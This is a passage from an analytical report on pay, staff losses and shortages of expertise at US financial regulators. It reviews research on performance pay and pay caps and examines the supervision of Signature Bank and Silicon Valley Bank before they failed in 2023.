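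Favours are easiest to detect where researchers can link one official's decision to one future employer. Duchin and Wang cite Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), who found that US patent examiners granted more patents, and less-cited ones, to the firms that later hired them. The schooling and favours explanations are probably each right about some people, and broad measures of strictness, such as total enforcement actions, fit schooling better mainly because they can't detect selective favours. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarizes a legal study that concluded that limits on former regulators should depend on the agency they leave and the job they take.

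### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

Higher pay at banks had little to do with the largest recent staff losses at US financial regulators. About 18% of the SEC's employees left in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026). Most of them took an incentive to leave voluntarily, and the SEC told GAO that it had dismissed nobody in response to the administration's orders. By May 2025 the agency's staff had already fallen from a peak of around 5,000 to 4,200, and the legal and investment management divisions were hit hardest (The Trusted Professional's *SEC Faces Staffing Crossroads Amid Agency Retrenchment*). The SEC ran only one deferred-resignation programme, which accepted no one after 17 May 2025. Its *Deferred Resignation Program (DRP) Participant Count Since 5/17/2025* (2026) notes that total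 headcount also reflects departures outside the programme, so the fall in staff doesn't measure the programme's effect.

It is clearer how people left the FDIC. The agency lost about 9% of its staff in the first months of 2025, mostly through deferred resignation, followed by layoffs of probationary employees and then normal turnover, FEDweek reported. Over the whole year it shrank by about 1,300 people. The deferred-resignation, early-retirement and buyout figures given earlier total 882, or roughly two-thirds of that decline. If everyone else had left for better pay, pay would explain about a third of the decline, but the actual share must be smaller because some of them were laid off.

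The cuts reached specialists as well as support staff. The FDIC offices that supervise complex banks and wind up failed ones each lost roughly 20% of their people, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. In December 2025 the agency planned for 1,300 fewer employees in 2026 than it had authorized for 2025, including nearly 330 fewer examiners (Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Workforce Cuts Won't Detract From Agency Mission, Hill Says* (2025)). Much of this reduction probably reflects departures that had already happened. Travis Hill, then the acting chairman, said the agency had found places to cut without weakening its core work. But its Office of Inspector General put the workforce first among the agency's eight top challenges in 2026. The president's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut staff again at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission,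 according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*.

The FDIC had trouble keeping examiners even before the cuts. Past reports had found early-career examiners leaving at a higher rate than retirees, according to American Banker's *FDIC struggling with attrition, unresolved workplace issues*. The training version of Bond and Glode's model would predict departures at that stage, and they are expensive because examiners take years to train. But examiners may also have left for reasons other than pay. The same reports criticized the agency's workplace culture and its handling of sexual harassment. The inspector general had begun to review how well the FDIC was managing the risk of losing key staff, but the review went on hold when the cuts began (Regulatory Report's *FDIC suspends worker retention, succession management program*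 (2025)).

Britain's best-known episode also had more than one cause. Resignations at the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, doubled in the second quarter of 2010, according to a Financial Times report that Bond and Glode quote. The government had just announced plans to break up the regulator, and private firms had started hiring again.

Pay can still influence who accepts a buyout. Someone with a bank job waiting keeps the whole payment as a bonus, while someone who has to look for work may use it up before finding any. An offer made to everyone is therefore likely to appeal most to people close to retirement and people with good outside options, and the second group may include the specialists who are hardest to replace. Determining whether this happened at the FDIC or the SEC would require records of who left, how well they had performed and where they went, not just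 headcounts.

The cuts may also make future recruits more expensive. If people join a regulator partly for job security, layoffs and buyouts make it less attractive. In the example above, reducing the intrinsic benefit from 20 to 10 would raise the pay needed to hire a less able recruit from 30 to 40, so the same budget would hire a quarter fewer people.

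## Special pay powers at financial regulators and what they changed

An agency can offer recruits more money only if the law allows it. Congress gave US financial regulators this freedom in stages, and most of them used it both to raise the pay for a given job and to replace near-automatic step increases with performance pay based on an annual assessment. A new pay structure can make the job better for some employees and worse for others even if average pay stays the same. The two changes sometimes happened together, which makes it hard to tell what effect each one had.

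### What the laws allow

The OCC had been exempt from the General Schedule since 1974. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA) gave several other regulators similar freedom over pay. Congress passed it after hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, failed in the 1980s at great cost to taxpayers.

The comparability duty described earlier comes from section 1206 of that act, now 12 U.S.C. 1833b. According to OpenJurist's *12 U.S.C. § 1833B*, the agencies must inform each other and Congress of their pay and benefits, but need only "seek to maintain comparability". The section contains no formula, penalty or maximum, so any ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the OCC's cap on total pay.

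The section doesn't mention banks either. Three agencies that all paid $100,000 for work that banks valued at $150,000 would satisfy the duty perfectly.

| Regulator | Law that set the duty | Whose pay it must seek to match | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | FIRREA, 1989 | The other agencies in the section | Premiums from insured banks |
| OCC | FIRREA, 1989 | The same, plus the Federal Reserve Board | Fees from the banks it supervises |
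| SEC | A 2002 law on securities fees | The FIRREA agencies and the CFTC | Congress, offset by fees on trades |
| CFTC | The 2002 farm bill | The FIRREA agencies | Congress |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | The other agencies in the section | The Federal Reserve |

The SEC and the CFTC (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission) must seek pay comparability with the banking regulators, which have no such duty in return, as GAO pointed out in its 2007 review. The Federal Reserve Board doesn't have to match other agencies' pay, but it agreed to share its pay information.

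The last column matters because a regulator with the legal power to pay more still needs the money to do so. A banking regulator can pass the cost of a raise on to the banks, but the SEC and the CFTC have to get the money from Congress. In the 2005 appraisal year, the SEC had no funds for senior officers' performance bonuses and didn't finish rating the officers. The former regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also depended on Congress, and it decided against a retirement plan that its own consultant had recommended, partly because of budget limits.

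### How regulators compared their pay

Congress never defined comparability, so the agencies had to decide what it meant. Seven of the ten regulators GAO reviewed had hired consultants, who sent other agencies a list of job descriptions and asked what each paid for the closest match. The FDIC aimed to keep total pay for each occupation and grade within 10% of the average at the FIRREA agencies. The OCC also allowed a 10% margin but used the median instead of the average. Four agencies, including the SEC, had no specific benchmark. Some surveys also covered private employers, though the law didn't require it.

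Matching jobs was difficult because agencies used different grades and gave the same title to different work. Small agencies complained about answering one survey after another, and in December 2006 the regulators set up a group to consider a common survey.

The resulting pay was only roughly comparable across agencies. In Washington in 2006, the OCC added 8% to base pay for location, while the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings and loans, added 25.9%. In San Francisco, the additions ranged from 25.14% at the SEC to 46.7% at the OTS. These figures exaggerate the differences in total pay, because an agency with a small location payment may have higher base pay.

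A more important difference for performance pay is how close base pay was to the maximum for the job. The average OCC examiner had base pay of $92,371, or 52% of the maximum, partly because the agency had recently hired many new examiners. The average SEC attorney had base pay of $124,379, or 98% of the maximum, which left little room to reward a good assessment with a raise.

### Where people went

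GAO counted 15,627 employees who resigned from nine financial regulators or moved from them to other federal agencies from 1990 to 2006. The count leaves out retirements, and GAO had no data on the Federal Reserve Board. Of those who left, 86% resigned from the federal government. Moves to another financial regulator peaked at 97 in 1991, when the nine agencies had nearly 20,000 employees, and fell as low as 16 in 1997.

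GAO suggested that so few moves might mean the comparability laws had kept regulators from competing for staff, as Congress intended, but this seems doubtful. The SEC and the CFTC had no comparability duty until 2002, and the CFTC paid 25% less than the FIRREA agencies before its 2003 raise. If pay differences led many people to switch regulators, this gap should have had that effect, but GAO found no trend in the moves. Staff may have stayed because their skills don't transfer easily, for example from futures law to bank examination. The figures also start after the 1989 law, so they can't show how many people moved before it.

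The regulators told GAO that their main competitors were private employers, but none of the nine tracked where its former staff went. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026) matched payroll records to online career profiles and found 904 people who had left financial regulators, 85% of them for for-profit companies. In 2023 dollars, the leavers had earned an average of about $135,000 in government. Their first jobs afterwards paid about $206,000 in base salary (52% more) and nearly $299,000 including bonuses and other pay (2.2 times as much).

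These are better comparisons than the earlier averages for whole banks, because they describe jobs that regulators actually took. But they cover only people who left, and they probably had better offers than those who stayed. Younger people and recent hires are overrepresented among the profiles, and the database estimates pay from job title, employer and location. The jobs also varied widely in seniority, with over 40% of leavers starting as directors or higher and almost a third taking junior or associate posts.

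### The SEC in 2002 and the CFTC in 2003

The SEC used its new powers at once. In 2002 it left the General Schedule, substantially raised its pay ranges to match the FIRREA agencies, and began to base raises on performance. A commission that examined the old pay structure, quoted by Chen and colleagues, found that promotion to supervisor often meant "more responsibility with no increase in pay".

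Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same year, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act gave the SEC many new rules to write and made people who understood those rules more valuable to companies. Private hiring was also weak after the fall in technology shares. Comparing the number of SEC departures before and after 2002 therefore can't separate the effects of higher pay, performance pay, more work and a poor job market. GAO found that the share of staff leaving the nine regulators tended to fall from 1990 to 2006, but this finding combines all nine and doesn't isolate the effect of the SEC's raise.

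The CFTC left the General Schedule in 2003 and raised base pay by 20% for all eligible employees. It introduced a new appraisal system in October 2006, with merit raises due to follow in July 2007. Because the changes came one at a time, it is easier to separate the effects of pay level from those of pay structure, but evidence from one small agency can't be conclusive.

### Performance pay and exits

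Chen and colleagues studied pay structure at nine agencies that adopted performance pay between 1981 and 2006. The OCC was the first, followed by several smaller regulators in the early 1990s, the Internal Revenue Service in 2000, the SEC in 2002, the FDIC in 2003 and the CFTC in 2006. The main sample has 31,871 employees, including some from a tenth agency that never adopted performance pay.

The estimate uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at similar agencies from the change at the agency that adopted performance pay. Suppose 8% of an agency's staff left each year before performance pay and 11% left each year afterwards. If the rate at similar agencies fell from 8% to 7.5% over the same years, the estimated effect is 3.5 percentage points rather than 3. The method assumes that without the reform, departure rates in the two groups would have changed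 by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues used a "stacked" version of this method. For each reform, they built a separate dataset running from three years before the change to three years after, then combined the datasets. Almost none of the comparison agencies had adopted performance pay yet. This approach avoids comparing an agency with one that has recently changed its own pay. They also compared people in the same occupation and year, so a boom in demand for lawyers wouldn't distort the result.

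| Outcome | Change after performance pay |
|---|---|
| Leaving government in a given year | Up 3.4 to 4.5 points, or 43% to 57% of the sample average |
| Working on a new rule in a given year | Up 15 to 16 points, or 63% to 68% of the average |
| Leavers' starting base salary in the private sector | Up 53% |
| Promotion to senior rank in a given year | Up 0.8 to 0.9 points |
| A real pay cut of at least 2.95% in a given year | Up 2.1 to 3.8 points |
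| Average government pay | No clear change |

In an agency of 1,000 people, the first row would mean 34 to 45 more departures a year, on top of about 79. Retirements explain little of the increase, since around 94% of it came from people under 60. Exits had followed similar trends at treated and comparison agencies before the reforms. They then rose sharply at the treated agencies, peaked within two years and fell back towards the end of the three-year window. This looks more like a temporary period of sorting than a permanent rise in turnover, but the window is too short to be sure.

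The pay cuts in the table were milder than they sound. An employee who gets no raise in a year when prices rise by just over 3% takes a pay cut of 2.95% after inflation.

Performance pay didn't necessarily involve large sums either. GAO described an FDIC agreement for 2006 to 2009 that gave the top group of non-managers a 5% raise and the lowest satisfactory group 2.4%. On a salary of $100,000, the difference is $2,600 in the first year. If two employees started on the same salary and stayed in those groups for ten years, the one in the top group would end up earning about 29% more.

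### Why people left

These reforms drove people out even though one of their aims was to keep good staff. Private employers usually tie pay more closely to performance than the government does, so someone who simply disliked performance pay would have had little reason to leave for a bank.

Chen and colleagues attribute the departures to two changes. First, employees worked harder and became more valuable to outside employers, partly by learning more on the job, as in the schooling view of the revolving door. Promotion also became a better signal of ability once it no longer came with seniority. Second, the government job became less attractive. Pay was less predictable and more unequal, with its standard deviation rising by 26%, and a supervisor's annual judgement mattered more. Together, these changes led some people to leave who would have stayed if only one had occurred.

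The evidence for the first change is suggestive. Rule writers produced more documents, but the figures cover only 724 people and the reforms of 2002, 2003 and 2006. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have increased rulemaking at the SEC after 2002 whatever the agency did about pay. Document counts also don't measure the quality of the rules, and employees paid for visible output may neglect work that nobody counts. The higher salaries of employees who left could mean that performance pay improved everyone's job prospects elsewhere, or that it led people who already had good prospects to leave.

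There is better evidence that distrust of appraisals played a part. The reforms raised annual exits by 4.1 points among people with few colleagues in the same occupation and office, and by 2.6 points among those with many. Supervisors can judge an examiner more fairly when they can compare her with many others in the same job. In agencies where more staff said in a 2008 survey that they didn't understand how to earn each rating, exits rose by 3.8 points, while in the others they didn't rise. However, the survey took place after the reforms, so it couldn't include people who had already left.

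The distrust had some basis. GAO found that the SEC had no written criteria for sorting non-executives into the four categories that guided their merit raises, which could be as high as 4.41%. At the FDIC, union representatives said that nobody told employees how managers ranked them against their peers. In a 2006 government survey, the share of staff who thought their work unit meaningfully recognized differences in performance ranged from 24.9% at the CFTC to 41.6% at the OCC.

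### Who stayed

Chen and colleagues conclude that the people who stayed were more attached to public service. They couldn't measure attachment directly, so they used two indirect measures. The first was whether someone had joined during a recession, perhaps because private jobs were scarce. Exits rose by 5.2 points among recession recruits and 2.9 points among others. The second was how much salary someone had given up to join. Exits rose by 4.1 points among those who had given up little and showed no clear change among those who had given up a lot.

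Both comparisons point in the same direction, but the evidence from each is weak. The differences barely meet the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance, and the salary comparison uses only about 5,200 yearly observations. Someone who joined in a recession may also come to love the work.

The results are less clear on whether regulators lost their ablest people, which matters more for the expertise gap. Exits rose by 3.9 points among employees who had earned less than their tenure, education and office would predict, but by only 1.5 points among those who had earned more. This would mean that weaker staff left if the old system had paid for ability. But if it had rewarded patience or good relations with a supervisor, the low earners might include able people it had underpaid. Chen and colleagues emphasize the loss of people with good outside options, but their data fit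 either reading.

This complicates Bond and Glode's prediction that the most able regulators leave first when banking becomes more attractive. Here the change began inside the agency, and the people it pushed out may have had good job offers, bad relations with their managers, or both.

### Could higher pay explain the results?

The reforms might have changed the level of pay as well as its structure, as they did at the SEC. Chen and colleagues compared average pay before and after the reforms and found no statistically significant change. But their estimates, which range from 2.6% to 5%, are too imprecise to rule out a rise of around 10%.

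A raise should have encouraged people to stay in government, though, so ignoring it would make performance pay look less harmful to retention than it was. Higher pay could have increased exits if private employers based their offers on current salaries, but that effect seems unlikely to outweigh the incentive to stay for the higher pay.

Other changes that happened at the same time are more worrying. According to GAO, the FDIC was shrinking for part of the period from 1990 to 2006 and offered buyouts. Any buyouts soon after 2003 would look like departures caused by performance pay. But the FDIC can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't take part in the survey used to compare clear and unclear appraisal systems, and exits still rose in the agencies with unclear systems.

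The dates that Chen and colleagues use are also imprecise. GAO reported that the FDIC began introducing performance pay in 1998, five years before their date. The CFTC's merit raises came after the date they use. The SEC gave everyone a 2.1% raise in its 2005 appraisal cycle, including the few employees it had rated unacceptable. Such errors would usually make a real effect harder to detect rather than produce a false one.

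A more basic limit is the small number of agencies. Two of the nine had performance pay from the start or as far back as the data go, so there are at most seven before-and-after comparisons. The sample includes thirty thousand employees, but they add less evidence than that number suggests because everyone at an agency went through the same reform. Chen and colleagues adjust their margins of error for this, but with only ten agencies, the adjusted margins are often still too narrow.

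A second reform supports their result. In 2004 the government introduced performance pay for the Senior Executive Service and raised its maximum salary. The exit rate rose by about 4 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the average, relative to that of managers at agencies outside the system. Since the reform covered hundreds of agencies, an event at one of them can't explain the rise. But the comparison group is odd, since it includes the Smithsonian Institution and the US Tax Court, whose managers may have had very different careers.

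Together, the two reforms are good evidence that performance pay caused more people to leave. The evidence on why they left and what kind of people they were is mostly correlational.

### Raising the cap instead

Chen and colleagues also built a model of a regulator who decides each year how hard to work and whether to quit. Government pay in the model has a floor and a cap, but private pay does not. They fitted the model to senior executives and estimated that the average one valued a dollar of private salary at 47 cents of government salary, so a private job paying $282,000 was worth about as much to her as a government job paying $134,000. Among executives observed after the reform, a private dollar was worth about 42 cents, which is consistent with executives who were less attached to government work having left.

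In the model, increasing the weight of performance in pay by 1% raises exits by 0.8% and effort by 0.11%. Increasing the cap by 1% lowers exits by 1% and raises effort by only 0.02%. A government that wanted more effort without more turnover could therefore raise both. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are about executives rather than examiners. But they suggest that an agency whose main problem is retention should start by raising the cap, especially if its staff are as close to the maximum salary as the SEC's attorneys were in 2006.

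### The SEC's pay cap and detection

A cap might affect how hard people work as well as whether they stay. The preliminary working paper *When There's A Cap on SEC Pay* (Au, Barnes and Tremblay, 2023) examines SEC employees below officer level who earned the highest salary the agency allowed, between 5% and 9% of the total. In parts of the country where a larger share of the SEC staff within 100 miles were at the cap, the authorities and firms uncovered less financial misconduct and more people left the SEC.

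Firms in these areas also reported higher profits relative to their assets, mainly because of accounting choices about when to count income and costs. The pattern appeared only where neighbouring firms had engaged in misconduct, and only among firms that weren't in financial distress. Au and colleagues think distressed firms didn't show it because the SEC already watches them closely. Shareholders brought more lawsuits in areas with many capped staff, which made up for some but not all of the missing enforcement.

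Au and colleagues argue that the cap is a fair test because national politics, not local conditions, determine it. That is true of the cap itself, but the share of an office's employees who reach it depends on how senior they are and how high salaries are in its city. Firms in high-salary cities may differ from firms elsewhere in many ways. Lower detection can also mean that there was less to detect, although the profit figures make this less likely.

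The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Earlier research cited in the paper credits the SEC with detecting only about 5% to 10% of known cases. For a few capped employees to lower the overall rate noticeably, the SEC would need much more influence than its share of detections implies, perhaps because firms fear it. The result is best read as a correlation consistent with capped staff trying less hard.

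Promotion is the main way for someone at the top of her grade to earn more. Kalmenovitz's earlier paper, *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2021), found that SEC enforcement attorneys with more to gain from promotion did more enforcement. This result is harder to interpret than the effect of a reform that covers a whole agency at once, because attorneys with a large raise ahead are often at a different career stage from those without one. Still, it suggests that money can motivate regulators without a new appraisal system, as long as a promotion comes with a substantial raise.

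### Paying examiners like bondholders

The law professors Todd Henderson and Frederick Tung proposed a much stronger form of performance pay in *Pay for Regulator Performance* (2012). They argued that bank examiners had too little reason to act against excessive risk before the financial crisis. Under their proposal, examiners would receive part of their pay in units whose value follows the shares and debt of the bank they examine, with most of the weight on debt. They would also receive a bonus that depended on closing a failing bank at the right time.

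The emphasis on debt matters because shareholders can gain from risks that hurt lenders. Suppose an examiner holds $30,000 in units that follow the bank's bonds and $10,000 in units that follow its shares. The bank starts a risky line of lending, which raises its share price by 15% and lowers the value of its bonds by 8%. She gains $1,500 and loses $2,400, so she is $900 worse off and has a reason to object. If all $40,000 had followed the shares, she would have gained $6,000 by keeping quiet.

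One objection is that she would also lose money by telling the truth. If she makes the bank admit that it has graded troubled loans as sound, the bonds will probably fall. The closing bonus is meant for the most extreme case, in which she has to shut the bank and destroy the value of her own units, but most of her work involves smaller problems. She could still gain overall if early action prevented larger losses later and she stayed in the job long enough to benefit.

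Bond prices also leave out some of what a regulator should care about. If investors expect the government to rescue a large bank, its bonds may hold their value while the risk to taxpayers grows. Bondholders lose little when a bank treats its customers badly, and may even profit. Many small banks have no publicly traded bonds or shares, so someone would have to estimate the value of the units, perhaps using the examiner's own ratings.

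The proposal would also face the problems of much milder schemes. An examiner could do excellent work and still lose money because interest rates rose and every bank's bonds fell. Comparing the bank with similar ones would remove some of this noise but make her pay harder to understand. If raises of a few percent were enough to make regulators leave when they distrusted the appraisals, pay that moved with the bond market could drive out many more, including examiners who are good at finding bad loans but do not want to take that risk.

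## Shortages of expertise at financial and technology regulators

Better incentives help only if examiners can recognize problems. It is hard to measure whether a regulator has enough people with that expertise, because payroll records show grades and salaries rather than knowledge. Researchers and auditors therefore count indicators that tend to accompany expertise.

### Measuring what a regulator knows

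Qualifications are the easiest measure of expertise to count, because an agency knows how many of its staff are lawyers, accountants or economists. Lucca and colleagues relied on degrees when they studied whether regulators lose talent in booms. But a degree only shows what someone studied, perhaps twenty years ago, and a person with a doctorate in economics may never have read a loan file. Industry experience is closer to what the work requires, but it goes out of date, and a former trader may still have a trader's sympathies.

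Auditors often gauge shortages of expertise by counting specialist posts and how many of them are vacant. This works only if the agency created enough posts, since a team of three that should have nine members can have no vacancies. Hours spent per firm measure attention rather than expertise, because an hour from a novice counts the same as an hour from an expert.

The number of problems detected is the measure closest to a regulator's purpose. But a low number can mean either that examiners missed many problems or that the firms were well run. Examiners can also correctly identify dozens of problems at a bank without getting the bank to fix them, which the count doesn't show.

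### SEC directors who had worked in finance

Harry Markopolos uncovered Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and gave the SEC detailed evidence of it, but the agency didn't open a formal investigation for almost a decade. He blamed the delay on a staff of lawyers who had never worked in finance. Blann (2023) tested a version of this complaint in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*, which studies the directors of the regional offices that conduct most of the agency's investigations.

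Blann used SEC press releases to identify which directors had worked in finance or accounting before joining the agency. In a 2023 summary for Duke University, he reported that under 20% had. Offices changed directors at different times, so he could use the difference-in-differences method described earlier to estimate the effect of gaining a director with financial experience.

In the January 2026 version of the paper, directors with financial experience opened 62% more investigations, or four to five more per office each year, which implies that an office would otherwise open about seven. The 2023 summary reports a 29% increase in a different measure, the chance that the SEC would investigate a given company. That chance averaged 4.2% and was 1.2 percentage points higher under these directors.

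Blann also found that directors with financial experience completed investigations faster and opened more consequential ones, which makes it less likely that they were just opening many weak cases. They opened more cases about fraud and disclosure, but he found no evidence that they opened more about technical legal matters. The difference was also larger for companies with complicated finances. This pattern suggests that knowledge explains the difference, since directors who were simply more aggressive would probably have opened more cases of every kind.

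The main doubt is that the SEC, which chooses the directors, might send someone with an accounting background to an office where it already expects accounting fraud. Such directors are also rare, so a few energetic people could account for much of the result. A former banker may also have friends in the industry who pass on tips, which would increase investigations even if she understood balance sheets no better than her predecessor.

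If the result is right, an agency with little money could benefit from hiring a few senior people with the right background, which would cost far less than raising everyone's pay. A regional director doesn't read most of the files, so her experience must matter largely through which cases she approves and what she asks her staff. But Blann studied directors, so his estimate doesn't show what would happen if the SEC hired investigators with the same experience.

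### Banks that get more of their supervisors' time

Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would make supervision look harmful. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) used the Federal Reserve's geography to avoid this problem. The Federal Reserve has twelve districts, and each district's Reserve Bank supervises the bank holding companies (companies that own banks) based there. The largest companies in a district get extra attention, even if they would not be among the largest in another district.

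According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, a bank among the five largest in its Federal Reserve district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size outside the top five. A bank with $40 billion in assets that ranks third in its district will therefore probably get more supervision than a bank of the same size and similar business that ranks twelfth in New York's, for reasons that have little to do with risk.

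Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with banks in other districts that were similar in characteristics such as size, share of local deposits, complexity and types of lending. The top-ranked banks had a 15% to 25% smaller share of troubled loans. If 2% of the comparison bank's loans were troubled, for example, 1.5% to 1.7% of the top-ranked bank's would be. The top-ranked banks also had steadier earnings and share prices, especially in downturns, while being no less profitable and growing about as fast. The estimates imply that 20% more supervisory hours go with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings, which the researchers treat as equivalent to extra capital of 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

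A bank that is large relative to others in its area could have other advantages, such as loyal local customers, that might also make it safer. Hirtle and colleagues tried several ways of accounting for this and got similar results, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

For the expertise gap, the more important limit is that the researchers observed how many hours supervisors worked, not how good the work was. They therefore can't say whether a bank would be better off with 1,200 hours from novices or 1,000 from experts. But they do suggest ways that supervisors' attention could help even if supervisors know less than the bank. Regular questions about risk may strengthen the bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want to grow faster. A request for data may lead the bank to build a system it should have had anyway. Supervisors also see many banks,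 so they can pass on good practice from one to another.

Attention from supervisors may partly make up for missing expertise, at least at banks whose managers take the supervisors' questions seriously. Hirtle and colleagues also describe how it could fail, for example if supervisors lack the resources to work effectively at a large and complex institution. Two banks that failed in March 2023 closely fit that description.

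### Signature Bank and the vacant posts

Signature Bank, in New York, grew from $43 billion in assets at the end of 2017 to $118 billion four years later. By the end of 2022, 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They did so after two other banks collapsed, and New York State closed Signature on 12 March 2023. The FDIC's chief risk officer reviewed the agency's supervision of the bank, and the agency released the results seven weeks after the closure (FDIC, 2023).

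The FDIC assigns a dedicated team of examiners to each large bank. Signature Bank's team had three authorized posts in 2017, five from 2018 to 2021 and seven in 2022. It had at least one vacancy 60% of the time, and 17 people served on it in about six years, not counting temporary help from the field. Even a full team would have been stretched, with one authorized post for every $14 billion of the bank's assets in 2017 and one for every $24 billion in 2021.

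The hardest post to fill was examiner-in-charge, the head of the team. The previous holder's five-year contract ran out at the end of 2021. The New York office advertised the job twice and found no qualified applicants, so a supervisor filled the post for much of 2022 on top of his existing job.

These problems extended beyond one bank. Since 2020, an average of 40% of the New York region's 61 posts for large-bank examiners had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. Officials there said it took at least six months to become familiar with a bank like Signature. Temporary examiners often left around the time they became useful, and permanent staff had to spend time teaching them.

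Officials named pay as one reason for the vacancies on the FDIC's Signature Bank team, since private firms and some other regulators paid more and New York is expensive. Some of the competition also came from inside the FDIC, which has its own pay scale. Examiners could find FDIC jobs at the same grade that were easier, carried less responsibility and didn't require them to be on site. Fewer people wanted to join the Signature team once they heard it was short-staffed. A general raise would help the FDIC compete with banks, but it wouldn't reduce this internal competition, because the easier jobs would get the same raise.

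The review also contains unusually direct evidence that expertise affects what examiners find. In March 2022 the New York office sent experienced staff to examine how Signature's board and managers ran the bank. The staff found fundamental weaknesses, which officials thought had probably existed for years without earlier teams noticing. The main difference from earlier examinations was the staff, since the bank and the examiners' legal powers were the same.

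The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the bank had more than doubled in size since 2019 and some of the weaknesses may have been new. The officials supervising the understaffed team also had an interest in blaming vacancies rather than their own decisions. Still, their account fits the rest of the record. The office had to rewrite many of the team's reports because they weren't good enough, and half of the 36 letters about specific examinations reached the bank more than 45 days after the closing meeting.

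### What the FDIC knew about Signature

The experienced examiners discussed their findings with Signature's managers and several directors in May 2022, but the bank didn't receive them in writing until 23 January 2023. The New York office had held the letter back because it wanted to issue its annual report for 2021 first, and that report wasn't finished. The report came out in December 2022 and described oversight by the board and senior managers as satisfactory. Six weeks later, the office told the same board in the letter that its governance needed improvement. The bank's reply was due on 9 March, but it asked for more time and failed on 12 March.

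The office chose to delay that letter even though it had the findings, so a shortage of expertise doesn't explain the delay. Its officials argued that the bank knew what the letter would say and should have started fixing the problems in May, but two directors complained that their managers had described the findings as milder than the letter did. The FDIC's reviewers concluded that the letter mattered because Signature had a history of responding slowly.

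Examiners had also known about the problem that eventually caused the bank to fail. They raised concerns about its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back) in every examination cycle from 2018, and lowered its liquidity rating in 2019. But they kept rating its management as satisfactory until 11 March 2023, the day before it closed. The FDIC's reviewers thought lowering the management rating would have been prudent as early as the second half of 2021.

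Outside accountants reached similar conclusions in the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023), which was required because of the size of the loss. They counted 49 open recommendations and three more-serious matters that the FDIC had raised with the bank's board, and found that the agency had missed several chances to lower the bank's management rating. A federal listing of the report shows that the last of their six recommendations to remain open was for the FDIC to reconsider how it attracts, keeps and allocates staff.

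### Silicon Valley Bank and the unfinished downgrade

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because new ones paid more. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when California closed the bank.

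The Federal Reserve also reviewed its own supervision. Its examiners had issued 54 formal findings about the bank and its parent company since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. The findings covered the board, risk management, internal audit and the bank's plans for finding cash in an emergency. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners identified weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but didn't make a formal finding about it until November 2022.

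The clearest case of supervisors knowing about problems without acting on them began in late 2021, when Silicon Valley Bank had just passed $100 billion in assets and moved to a new supervisory team that specialized in large banks. In November this team told the bank that its liquidity management fell short of the Fed's expectations. The team also considered rating the parent company's governance "Deficient-1", the second-lowest of four ratings. Supervisors decided that they didn't have enough support for this rating, because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. They examined governance in the spring of 2022 and issued the downgrade in August. They then planned an informal enforcement action, a memorandum of understanding about fixing the problems, but it was still in draft when the bank failed seven months after the downgrade.

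Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that after 2018 they began to feel pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's information technology because they didn't think senior policymakers would pursue it.

This case weakens the argument for relying on formal insulation. The Federal Reserve is about as well protected from outside pressure as any American regulator, but the pressure that staff described came from its own leadership. Rules against interference by politicians and bankers would not have stopped it.

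### Was it really a failure to act?

The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) put more weight on expertise and staffing. Until mid-2021, about three examiners were dedicated to Silicon Valley Bank. The colleagues who joined them for particular examinations came mostly from supervising smaller banks. People the inspector general interviewed said that these examiners didn't have enough experience with large, complex banks and so were less likely to notice certain weaknesses. They saw that the bank was profitable and rated its managers accordingly.

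The hours spent on the bank declined as it grew. The last column in the table is the inspector general's hours divided by the bank's approximate assets.

| Year | Supervisory hours | Bank's assets | Hours per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7,919 | almost $70 billion | about 113 |
| 2020 | 6,872 | over $100 billion | under 69 |
| 2022 | 24,719 | about $211 billion | about 117 |

Total hours more than tripled after the new team took over, but this only brought hours per dollar back to roughly their 2019 level. Hours per dollar is a crude measure, since a bank twice as large doesn't necessarily take twice as long to examine, but this bank was also becoming more complicated.

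A Federal Reserve program called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk, which uses a formula to recommend hours for each topic, had influenced how much time the earlier team spent. In 2019 it recommended 4,870 hours for Silicon Valley Bank, including 3,920 for lending and 50 for liquidity. It recommended 50 hours for liquidity again in 2020. The bank later failed because it couldn't pay its depositors. Examiners could and did exceed the recommended total, but one interviewee still called it "a detrimental handcuff". A Federal Reserve official told the inspector general that the program had been designed for community banks and never tested on larger ones.

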